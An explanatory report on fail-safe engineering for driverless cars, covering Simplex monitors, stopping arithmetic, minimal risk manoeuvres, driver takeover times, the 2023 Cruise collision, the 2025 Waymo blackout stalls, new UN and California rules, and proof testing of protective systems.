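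To decide when the monitor should switch controllers, engineers first work out the recoverable set, all the states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. The monitor must switch to the simple controller if the complex one could take the machine out of that set before the monitor's next check. If the monitor waits until the machine is visibly in danger, the simple controller may take over too late to keep it safe.

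A car approaching a stationary lorry shows the difference. Let *v* be the car's speed, τ the time the backup takes to start braking, and *b* its deceleration. The backup can stop the car in time only if the distance to the lorry is at least:

*v*τ + *v*²/(2*b*)

At 30 m/s, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², this comes to 15 + 75 = 90 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers another 3 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the backup at 93 metres or more. If it switches at 60 metres instead, the delay uses up 15 metres and the car hits the lorry at 19 m/s (68 km/h), even though the backup brakes exactly as its designers verified.

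By the same formula, a backup that brakes at only 2 m/s² needs 240 metres to stop. The monitor would then have to intervene when a careful human driver might not yet have braked, and many of its interventions would be false trips.

The US Air Force has applied the same logic to its F-16 fighters since 2014. Their Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the path of a standard recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up, and compares it with a terrain map. The system takes control only when the recovery path is about to come too close to the ground. The designers made it intervene late because pilots who routinely fly low would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them.

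Törngren and colleagues object that Simplex assumes a "closed world", in which engineers can determine the recoverable set when they design the machine. Unlike the ground, other road users move, so the recoverable set on a road depends on what they do next. The lorry in the example might start to reverse, or a van might pull into the gap. Törngren and colleagues' supervisor therefore also estimates risk as the car drives. That estimate may be wrong, so engineers can no longer claim that the backup is safe in every case, only that it is safe under stated assumptions about other road users.

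### Fifteen seconds of working brakes

A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* stops in *v*/*a* seconds and covers *v*²/(2*a*) metres. From 30 m/s, gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 15 seconds and 225 metres, while hard braking at 6 m/s² takes 5 seconds and 75 metres.

Stopping sooner isn't always safer, because a car behind may not be able to stop in time. If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 45 metres apart, and the second driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the second car needs 135 metres to stop. If the first car also brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 75 metres, so the second has only 120 metres and hits it. If the first car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², the second has 270 metres. Hard braking makes sense when there is an obstacle close ahead, or when the fault is so serious that the car may not remain controllable for the 15 seconds that gentle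 braking takes.

For those 5 or 15 seconds, the brakes, the steering, their power supply and at least one computer have to keep working. A car can therefore be fail-safe only if some of its parts are fail-operational or fail-degraded. Törngren and colleagues assume that designers can give the steering and brakes enough backup to achieve this, but note that there is no backup for some faults, such as a flat tyre.

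A car has an advantage over an aircraft because it needs its backup only briefly. A backup system that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has about a 0.0000004 chance of failing during a 15-second stop. For an airliner three hours from the nearest runway, the chance would be 0.0003, or 720 times as high. Törngren and colleagues note that a car can usually reach a safe stop in far less time than the trip takes, so its designers can let it abandon the trip.

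That calculation assumes that the backup was working when the main system failed. If the car tests its backup only once, at the start of a ten-hour working day, the chance that the backup has already failed at a random moment is about 0.0005. That is 1,200 times the chance that it fails during the stop. A continuous signal showing that the backup still works removes most of this risk, so it is more valuable than a better backup.

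### Where to stop

SAE International, an engineering body whose definitions for automated driving are widely used, defines the minimal risk condition by its purpose, which is to reduce the risk of a crash. A minimal risk manoeuvre brings the vehicle to that condition. ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard, covers the two simplest manoeuvres, braking in a straight line and stopping within the lane.

A car that stops in the fast lane can be in a minimal risk condition without being safe. ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, seems to distinguish the two conditions. According to Stolte and colleagues, it calls a system fail-safe only if the system reaches both a minimal risk condition and a safe state. The United Nations' new rules for automated driving use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition".

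GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance on those rules, under which the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. The possible outcomes it lists are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. The table ranks these by how good the stopping place is, and adds finishing the trip, which is fail-degraded operation and not a minimal risk condition.

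| Option | What must keep working | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the trip at reduced performance | Almost everything, until arrival | A further fault on the way |
| Leave the road and park | Perception, navigation, steering and brakes, for several minutes | Junctions, cyclists and pedestrians on the way |
| Pull over onto the shoulder | Steering, brakes and a view of the neighbouring lanes, for perhaps 15 to 30 seconds | A collision while changing lanes, or an obstacle on the shoulder |
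| Stop in the lane | Brakes and enough steering to follow the lane, for 5 to 15 seconds | Another vehicle hits the stationary car |

The best places to stop are the hardest for a faulty car to reach. Stopping in its lane requires the least capability, so the car must still be able to do that when the other options are unavailable. But Törngren and colleagues warn that simply stopping can be very risky in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel.

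Whether a faulty car should stop in its lane or drive on to an exit depends on how dangerous the fault makes each further minute of driving. If the next exit is two minutes away and a recovery truck would take 20 minutes to reach a car stopped in its lane, stopping at once is safer only when a minute of driving with the fault is more than ten times as dangerous as a minute of standing in the lane. Driving is probably nowhere near that dangerous for a car that has lost one of several side cameras, but it is much more dangerous than that for a car that can no longer detect what is ahead. On city streets, slow traffic makes a stopped car less of a hazard, so a milder fault is enough to justify stopping.

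The car can make this choice well only if it has diagnosed its own condition correctly. Stopping in the lane is the best response to a blind front sensor but a poor one to a dirty side camera, so a car that confuses the two faults will choose the wrong manoeuvre, even if it carries out that manoeuvre correctly.

### A human as the backup

Some automated cars rely on a person as their fallback. At SAE Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road but must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition without help, so everyone on board can sleep.

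In Simplex terms, the Level 3 driver is the simple controller, and the recoverable set depends on how quickly they can resume driving. Researchers have measured this delay many times, mostly in simulators. Participants watch a video or read while the car drives itself, then must take control when a warning sounds.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated vehicle in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). The average was 2.7 seconds, but the averages of the individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or tablet or doing something that occupied their eyes. They were faster when the situation was urgent, and when they had practised a takeover earlier in the experiment.

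Most of those experiments involved some urgency, but Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 26 drivers take control at their own pace on a simulated motorway. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and generally took longer when they had been reading. At 30 m/s, a car travels 81 metres in 2.7 seconds and 771 metres in 25.7 seconds. A system designed for the average driver would give many others too little time.

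Drivers who take over quickly can still drive badly. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but drove worse afterwards, braking more and checking their mirrors less. Takeover time usually ends when the driver touches the controls, but the driver may not yet understand the traffic at that point.

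Drivers probably take over more slowly on the road than in a simulator. Participants know that a researcher is watching, and they wait minutes for a warning that an owner might not hear for months. But they face no real danger, which may make some of them slower. The experiments are better evidence that takeover times vary widely than that a takeover takes any particular number of seconds.

UN Regulation 157 deals with this variation by requiring a second fallback. The regulation, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car may begin a minimal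 risk manoeuvre, with its hazard lights on and normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking. It must therefore be able to drive itself for more than half a kilometre after it signals the driver to take over. Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to be able to stop without its driver, although SAE's definition of Level 3 doesn't. A Level 3 car built to the regulation therefore already has part of what a Level 4 car needs.

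### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of them pulled away from a junction on Market Street beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian crossing against the signal passed in front of the Cruise car, but the Nissan hit her in the next lane and threw her back into the Cruise car's path.

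The Cruise car braked but hit the woman at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. Its part in the accident would have ended there if it had stayed still, but it set off again to pull over at the side of the road, with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching more than 7 mph (11 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found that the car had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some kinds of collision, including side impacts, and to stay put after others. The woman's legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout, but the software did not track her as a pedestrian once she was on the ground.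 The manoeuvre ended early, apparently because the software detected abnormal wheel movement and not because it had recognised a person.

The brakes, steering and computers all worked. The danger came from driving to the shoulder, which the designers had ranked above the traffic lane, as the table above does. Pulling over is reasonable after many minor collisions, since a car stopped in a lane blocks traffic and may be hit by another vehicle. But the ranking compares only stopping places and leaves out the risk of moving to them. A safe state must also include the safety of anyone under the car.

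Under a better rule, after any collision that might have involved a person, the car would move only if it had strong evidence that nobody was beneath or in front of it. Moving needlessly may kill someone, which is much worse than the delay and modest risk of another collision caused by staying put needlessly on a city street at night. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

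In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so the cars would stay stopped after a collision like this one. In its recall notice, the company estimated that without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, ordinary road testing was unlikely to reveal the flaw before somebody was hurt.

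California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It judged the cars unsafe for public use and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The department based that accusation on the video Cruise showed it the day after the collision, which it said ended at the first stop. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel found no intention to deceive, but found that Cruise's staff had failed to tell officials plainly about the dragging. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

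In September 2024, Cruise agreed in a consent order to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of crash reports. In November, the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December.

### What the rules now require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They cover Levels 3 to 5 and come in two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that UN Regulation 185 is binding in places such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea, where authorities approve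 a vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which each decide whether and how to adopt it into national law.

The binding version was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that the US government is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the global regulation, and has to give written notice if it finds that it can't. Meanwhile, Regulation 157 remains in force for the lane-keeping systems it covers.

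The new rules distinguish between automated features that need a "fallback user" and features that don't, much as SAE distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the automotive security software company AUTOCRYPT, a car that needs a fallback user must verify that this person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

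According to GlobalAutoRegs, the rules set out when the car must reach a safe state, but not how it should get there or where it should end up. Drafters considered explaining how cars with and without a fallback user might stop differently. They dropped the idea in the spring of 2026 because the working group had not fully explored the differences, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). One of the few numbers is in an amendment that the group proposed in May. In GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a table entry on fallback sets a deceleration of 4 m/s², the same value as in Regulation 157. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 m/s would stop in 7.5 seconds, over about 113 metres.

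This looseness is partly deliberate. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, documented safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-fail tests. His remarks appear in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. This approach is sensible because the right manoeuvre depends heavily on the road, the traffic and the fault, and a rule that always required pulling over would have required the Cruise car to do so. But it leaves manufacturers to decide what counts as a good place to stop, and approval authorities to judge those decisions. Guidance that could help them was still under review in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

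Manufacturers want the draft to be more precise in some places and less in others. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, complained to NHTSA that the draft required cars to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" without defining how well that is. It also questioned a requirement that bears directly on the Cruise case, that a car remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", because in many parts of the United States such a person may take a long time to arrive.

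The draft's default of waiting in the lane seems right for a system that can't reliably tell what it has hit. But the Alliance has a point that on a remote road in the dark, a car stopped in its lane could cause a second crash. Letting trained staff inspect the scene through the car's cameras and authorise a move would address that risk better than letting the car decide alone.

The reporting rules have a related gap. A manufacturer must report when a car needed to reach a mitigated risk condition but failed. In an April 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE noted that the text does not require such a report when the car stops in an unsafe place (a term the regulation doesn't define) or has conflicts with other road users on the way. A car that stopped on a level crossing and moved off before a train came might therefore count as a success. To learn whether these manoeuvres make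 people safer, regulators will need to know where the cars stopped and what happened on the way, as well as whether they stopped.

### Ships and aircraft

An autonomous ship can't hold its position by shutting down its engines, because wind and current carry it along, and it can anchor only where the water is shallow enough. DNV, a company that sets technical standards for ships, adopted the term "minimum risk condition" in its 2018 guideline on autonomous vessels. A ship needs several such conditions for different parts of a voyage. Drifting may be acceptable for hours in mid-ocean but for only minutes in a narrow strait. Near a harbour, the ship may have to keep its engines running to stay in place, so its fallback state can depend more on working machinery than a car's does.

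An aircraft's fallback has to include a landing. Garmin's Autoland, which the US Federal Aviation Administration first approved for a small aeroplane in 2020, takes over when the pilot can't fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It picks an airport based on distance, weather, fuel and runway length, announces the planned landing by radio, lands and shuts down the engine.

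Autoland is designed for situations where the pilot can no longer fly but the aircraft still works, so it can use the engine, sensors and flight controls at full performance. A car's supervisor, by contrast, takes over because part of the machine has failed, and it may not be able to identify exactly which part. Autoland also depends on people outside the aircraft. Controllers have to clear other traffic out of its way, and after landing the aeroplane stops on the runway and blocks it until somebody moves it.

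## What happens when a whole fleet stops at once?

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Many of the cars had nothing wrong with them and were waiting, as designed, for a person to confirm that they could go on.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

The power cut began around 1:09 p.m. after a fire at a substation of PG&E, the local electricity company, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 homes and businesses lost power, nearly one-third of PG&E's customers in the city.

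Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post about the outage, explains that a car may also request a "confirmation check" before crossing. The request goes to a remote assistant, a person who answers the software's questions, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

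Most of the times given below come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state bodies that issue permits to driverless taxi services. Waymo (2026) submitted one, and the other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency prepared with the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

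| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The power cut begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and answers take longer |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
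| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's filing does not record what happened to the patient.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company himself. According to Lightsource, he said he had asked Waymo to remove its cars,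 so it is unclear how far the suspension was the company's own decision.

These figures probably understate the number of incidents, because city staff were too busy to record them all. But SFMTA acknowledges that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Emergency calls were about 40% above average that day, and most were unrelated to driverless cars.

### 1,593 stops by 829 cars

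Waymo reported that 829 of its cars operated in the area affected by the blackout between noon and 11 p.m. and that they made 1,593 stops, about two per car on average. After a later city hearing, a company spokesperson gave The Voice of San Francisco a matching figure of just over 800 cars. In its summary of the hearing, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakenly wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, a figure that fits the number of stops rather than cars.

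The CPUC counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that its total includes routine delays, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and that it's not always certain the car needed help. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, including some where it was parked out of the way.

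Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stops, claiming it was confidential, but released it three weeks later. The company has not told the city how long the stops lasted or where they happened. Without those details, the total of 1,593 is a poor measure of disruption, since a three-minute stop on a side street counts the same as an hour-long stop in front of a fire station.

### How the queue grows

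The cars could handle most dark signals. According to Waymo, they crossed more than 7,000 that Saturday, so even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. Problems arose when the cars sent requests faster than the assistants could answer them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 cars are on the road and each asks for help after every 10 minutes of driving. If 20 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 40 requests a minute. The fleet would send nearly twice as many if no car had to queue.

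The queue therefore grows, but not forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It settles when 400 cars are driving, since they send 40 requests a minute, which is exactly what the assistants can answer. The other 400 are standing still, and each waits about 10 minutes. In general, if *N* is the number of cars, *T* the minutes of driving between requests and *m* the number of requests the assistants can answer per minute, then in an overloaded system:

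cars standing still ≈ *N* − *mT*

The table shows how suddenly the problem appears as requests become more frequent.

| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute if no car queued | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 8 | About 4 |
| 40 minutes | 20 | About 10 |
| 20 minutes | 39 | About 30 |
| 10 minutes | 76 | About 400 |
| 5 minutes | 145 | About 600 |

When requests rise from 8 to 39 a minute, the operator sees only a few more cars waiting, but when requests then double, half the fleet stops. This may be why Waymo saw no notable problems during the first hours of the outage and then had a serious one within an hour.

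A real queue can be worse than this. A waiting car holds up traffic, and the congestion can make more cars stop or ask for help. The generators in the Iberian blackout affected one another in a similar way, but much faster. Waiting cars can also trap each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of technology and law, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so assistants might have to free particular cars first. An assistant who handles each car separately may tell one to go while the car in front is still waiting for an answer.

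### What Waymo, the city and outside experts want

Waymo describes the blackout as a new kind of challenge, in which a check that had worked well in smaller outages failed at a larger scale. It has since changed its software to alert staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and to let the company mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's Chinmay Jain went further at the city hearing on 2 March 2026, saying that cars in a regional outage would not need to contact an assistant at dark lights at all. In its January filing, Waymo had told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that called for new rules in that proceeding.

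The city's complaint is mainly about planning and communication. SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where and for how long cars stop. It also pointed out that dispatchers had struggled to get an effective response from Waymo's hotline even before the blackout, on 8 June 2025, when the company addressed the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

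Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, told the hearing that fire and police crews had become a default roadside assistance service for Waymo. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, but the city documented at least four incidents in which they moved cars.

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Missy Cummings of George Mason University, two engineers who study automated vehicles, called for stricter regulation in an article in the Cyprus Mail. Cummings wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup assistance for a catastrophic failure. Koopman wants proof that a company that mishandled a blackout could handle an earthquake. Both would add permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. The queue example supports this last proposal, because the same assistants who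 can serve 400 cars with hardly any delay would leave half of an 800-car fleet stopped.

Waymo's strongest argument is that its cars have fewer serious crashes. At the hearing, its representative Michael Magee said that, compared with human drivers, its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. A San Francisco Chronicle column cites similar figures, also based on company data, but its writer objects that the industry defines safety too narrowly, as not running into things. If the figures are right, taking the cars off the road permanently would probably lead to more injuries, which is a good reason not to ban them. But the figures measure crashes and wouldn't include a patient who suffered because an ambulance was late, so they don't justify letting Waymo keep dispatchers on hold for 53 minutes.

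The hearing produced an apology but no new rules, because California regulates driverless taxis at state level. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps" and said the company had not paused service sooner because it wanted to get passengers to their destinations. Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. According to SFCTA, Waymo would not disclose the ratio of assistants to cars. The committee closed the item without further action.

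City records suggest that reaching Waymo was also slow on ordinary days. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) describes data that the magazine *Fast Company* obtained from the city's Traffic Management Center. Since 2024, the center's calls to Waymo about stopped cars have averaged about 20 minutes. Wilkins also writes that the 31 emergency calls during the blackout went unanswered, but the city's own filing describes long waits and slow responses.

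### The stranded cars of 4 July 2026

Waymo's cars blocked streets again on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge, although this time the traffic lights were working. Heavy traffic trapped dozens of them in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), and many people in the area lost mobile phone service. Waymo said "several" cars were affected and blamed extreme congestion. In Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, it also blamed unplanned road closures.

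Stopping in traffic is safe, if at all, only while the car can still move when the road clears. Some cars ran out of battery power and needed towing. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, writes that Waymo staff and local authorities took several hours to clear the cars.

A single disabled car can also hold up working ones. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo stood at a junction outside the Presidio with other Waymo cars lined up behind it. Human drivers gradually realised that the line wasn't moving and overtook it. Each waiting car may have treated the one ahead as ordinary stopped traffic. That is usually correct, but if every car in the line does so, they can wait indefinitely.

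The software changes made after December dealt with dark traffic signals, so they could do little about jammed roads, flat batteries or lost phone service. Koopman told ABC7 that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen assistants couldn't free 100 cars at once.

*WIRED* reported that nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco over a 90-minute period in June 2022 after losing contact with a company server. Their shared dependence on one server was enough to stop them, without a power cut or holiday traffic.

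### What California now requires

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which shares responsibility for driverless cars with the CPUC, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that the rules' emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, three days before the fireworks.

Companies must now answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also send an electronic "geofencing" directive, which marks an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. SFist's *Driverless Cars Will Start Getting Tickets In California Starting July 1* (2026) reports that cars must clear the area within two minutes, whereas Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* says that the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The second requirement is more realistic, because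 a car stuck in traffic may be unable to leave in two minutes, but it gives a fire crew less assurance that the area will be clear.

The 30-second rule has the same weakness. It would have spared dispatchers most of their time on hold in December, but a company can answer the phone promptly and still take 40 minutes to move the car.

The DMV can also limit how many cars a company operates, where they go, how fast they drive and in what weather. These powers may matter more than the notices that police can now issue for traffic violations, which carry no traditional fine. The DMV has shown that it will restrict a company. In November 2026, it banned Waymo from state freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents in construction zones, not mass stops.

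Another law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires companies to provide stronger operator support from 2028, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The fines would apply to a 40-minute obstruction like the ambulance's, but not to a car that blocks a fire engine for 20 minutes, which is a long time in a fire. At the federal level, Representative Kevin Mullin has proposed requiring live emergency hotlines and prompt compliance with geofencing requests, according to GrowSF, a local political group.

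### Comparing the remedies

The queue example gives a rough idea of what each remedy could achieve. It starts with 800 cars, 20 assistants and 400 cars standing still.

| Remedy | Result in the example | Who bears the cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Employ 40 assistants instead of 20 | Fewer than 50 cars standing | The company, which pays for staff it rarely needs |
| Halve the number of requests | Fewer than 50 cars standing | People at the junction, if a car misjudges it |
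| Answer the most disruptive cars first | Still 400, but fewer in critical places | Passengers and drivers stuck near the other cars |
| Park 400 cars before the queue forms | Fewer than 50 of the others standing | Passengers who lose their ride, and the company |
| Require the company to tow blocked cars quickly | The same queue, but shorter obstructions | The company instead of emergency crews |

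More assistants would help in any emergency that leaves communications working, but most of them would have little to do on a normal day. A company could reduce the cost by training other staff to step in, though they would have to start work within minutes because this kind of queue forms quickly.

Waymo has concentrated on reducing its cars' requests for confirmation. This is inexpensive and probably right for dark signals, given how many the cars had already crossed. But it gives up some protection, because the check was meant to stop cars from crossing when they shouldn't. During the blackout, police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that no longer requests confirmation has to recognise such an officer by itself.

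Staggering the cars' requests would do little in a long outage, because spreading them over a few extra minutes doesn't relieve an overload that lasts for hours. Answering the most urgent requests first is more useful. A car in front of a fire station should get an answer before one in a quiet street, even if its request came later. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems.

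Parking part of the fleet early keeps stopped cars out of the way, and the city loses very little transport. With 800 cars on the road, only 400 are moving at any moment. If the operator parks 400 of the 800 at the kerb before the queue forms, the assistants can keep up with the other 400, nearly all of which keep moving.

Waiting until the queue has formed is much worse. Suppose the operator suspends service when 400 cars are already standing still, and every car needs another 20 minutes of driving to reach its depot. The 800 cars will send about 1,600 more requests on the way, in addition to the 400 already waiting, and the assistants will need at least 50 minutes to answer them all. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo suspended its service. During the outage, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. That is a sensible way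 to reduce the load, but it would have worked better if Waymo had started an hour earlier.

An operator therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when to start parking cars. It could act when requests reach, say, 70% of what the assistants can handle, without waiting for the electricity company's estimate of when power will return. Waymo told the hearing that PG&E's estimates had been too optimistic. A rule like this will sometimes cause false trips, taking cars out of service for an outage that ends ten minutes later. These seem acceptable, provided that the cars stop at the kerb and let passengers finish their journeys where possible.

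Towing is the last resort, and requiring companies to tow their stopped cars would relieve the firefighters who now do some of this work. But tow trucks have to get through the same traffic, and a few trucks can't clear 60 cars quickly. Emergency crews will still need a way to move a car themselves, and the DMV's rules require companies to give them access to manual controls.

Most of these remedies depend on communication between the company and its cars, which an earthquake or a crowd of phone users can cut off. Each car therefore needs stored instructions for when it loses contact, such as to leave a junction when it can do so safely and park at the nearest kerb. It should not treat stopping in the middle of a junction as its minimal risk condition just because it lost contact there.

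## How can anyone show that a fail-safe works?

A driverless car may go months without using its stored instructions for what to do if it loses contact, and ordinary trips won't reveal a mistake in them. Most protective systems have this problem. They act only when something else has gone wrong, so their own faults can stay hidden until someone needs the protection.

The Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had such a hidden fault in December 2005. A petrol tank's level gauge stuck during a delivery, and the control room saw a steady level while the tank kept filling. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. According to the British regulators' 2011 report, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?*, nobody had fitted the padlock, because the people who installed and maintained the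 switch didn't know what the padlock was for. The petrol overflowed and its vapour exploded, injuring 43 people. Ordinary deliveries hadn't revealed the fault because they ended before the petrol reached the switch.

### How many successes are enough?

Suppose that an emergency brake fails on one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the brake has to act. If the demands are independent, its chance of working 3,000 times in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Engineers who see 3,000 demands without a failure can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the brake fails less than once per 1,000 demands. In general, to claim a failure probability below *p*, they need *n* demands without a failure, where:

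(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*

The 95% refers to how often the test would catch a bad brake. A brake that just misses the target would get through 3,000 demands without failing only about one time in twenty.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Demands needed if none fails | Demands needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
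| Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

Good equipment can also fail the test. A brake that fails once per 2,000 demands has half the failure rate the target allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 demands without a failure.

If a protection has to act once a year, 3,000 demands take 3,000 years, or one year with 3,000 identical machines. A test bench that creates one demand a minute needs 50 hours. The harder problem is making the test demands resemble real ones. Three thousand stops from the same speed on a dry track are nearly the same demand repeated, so they provide little evidence about braking on ice. The count also restarts whenever a software change could affect the brake.

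### Proof tests

In a proof test, technicians make a protection act and check the result. The earlier storage-tank example, with one test a year, gave a single sensor a 0.0044 chance of being dead when the tank needed it. That calculation assumed that each test finds every fault. If a test finds only a share *r* of them, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after *L* hours, the chance becomes:

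*r*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *r*)λ*L*/2

With *r* at 90%, yearly tests and an overhaul every 20 years, the first term is 0.0039 and the second is 0.0088. The total is about 0.013, three times the original figure. Testing every month would reduce the total only to 0.009, because the extra tests would miss the same faults, so a more thorough test would help more here than a more frequent one.

Thorough tests are more disruptive, however. To test a shutdown valve fully, operators have to close it, which stops the plant. Many therefore close it only part of the way while the plant runs. This can show that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it seals the pipe. Tests can also cause faults, for example when a technician disconnects a sensor and forgets to reconnect it.

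### Causing faults on purpose

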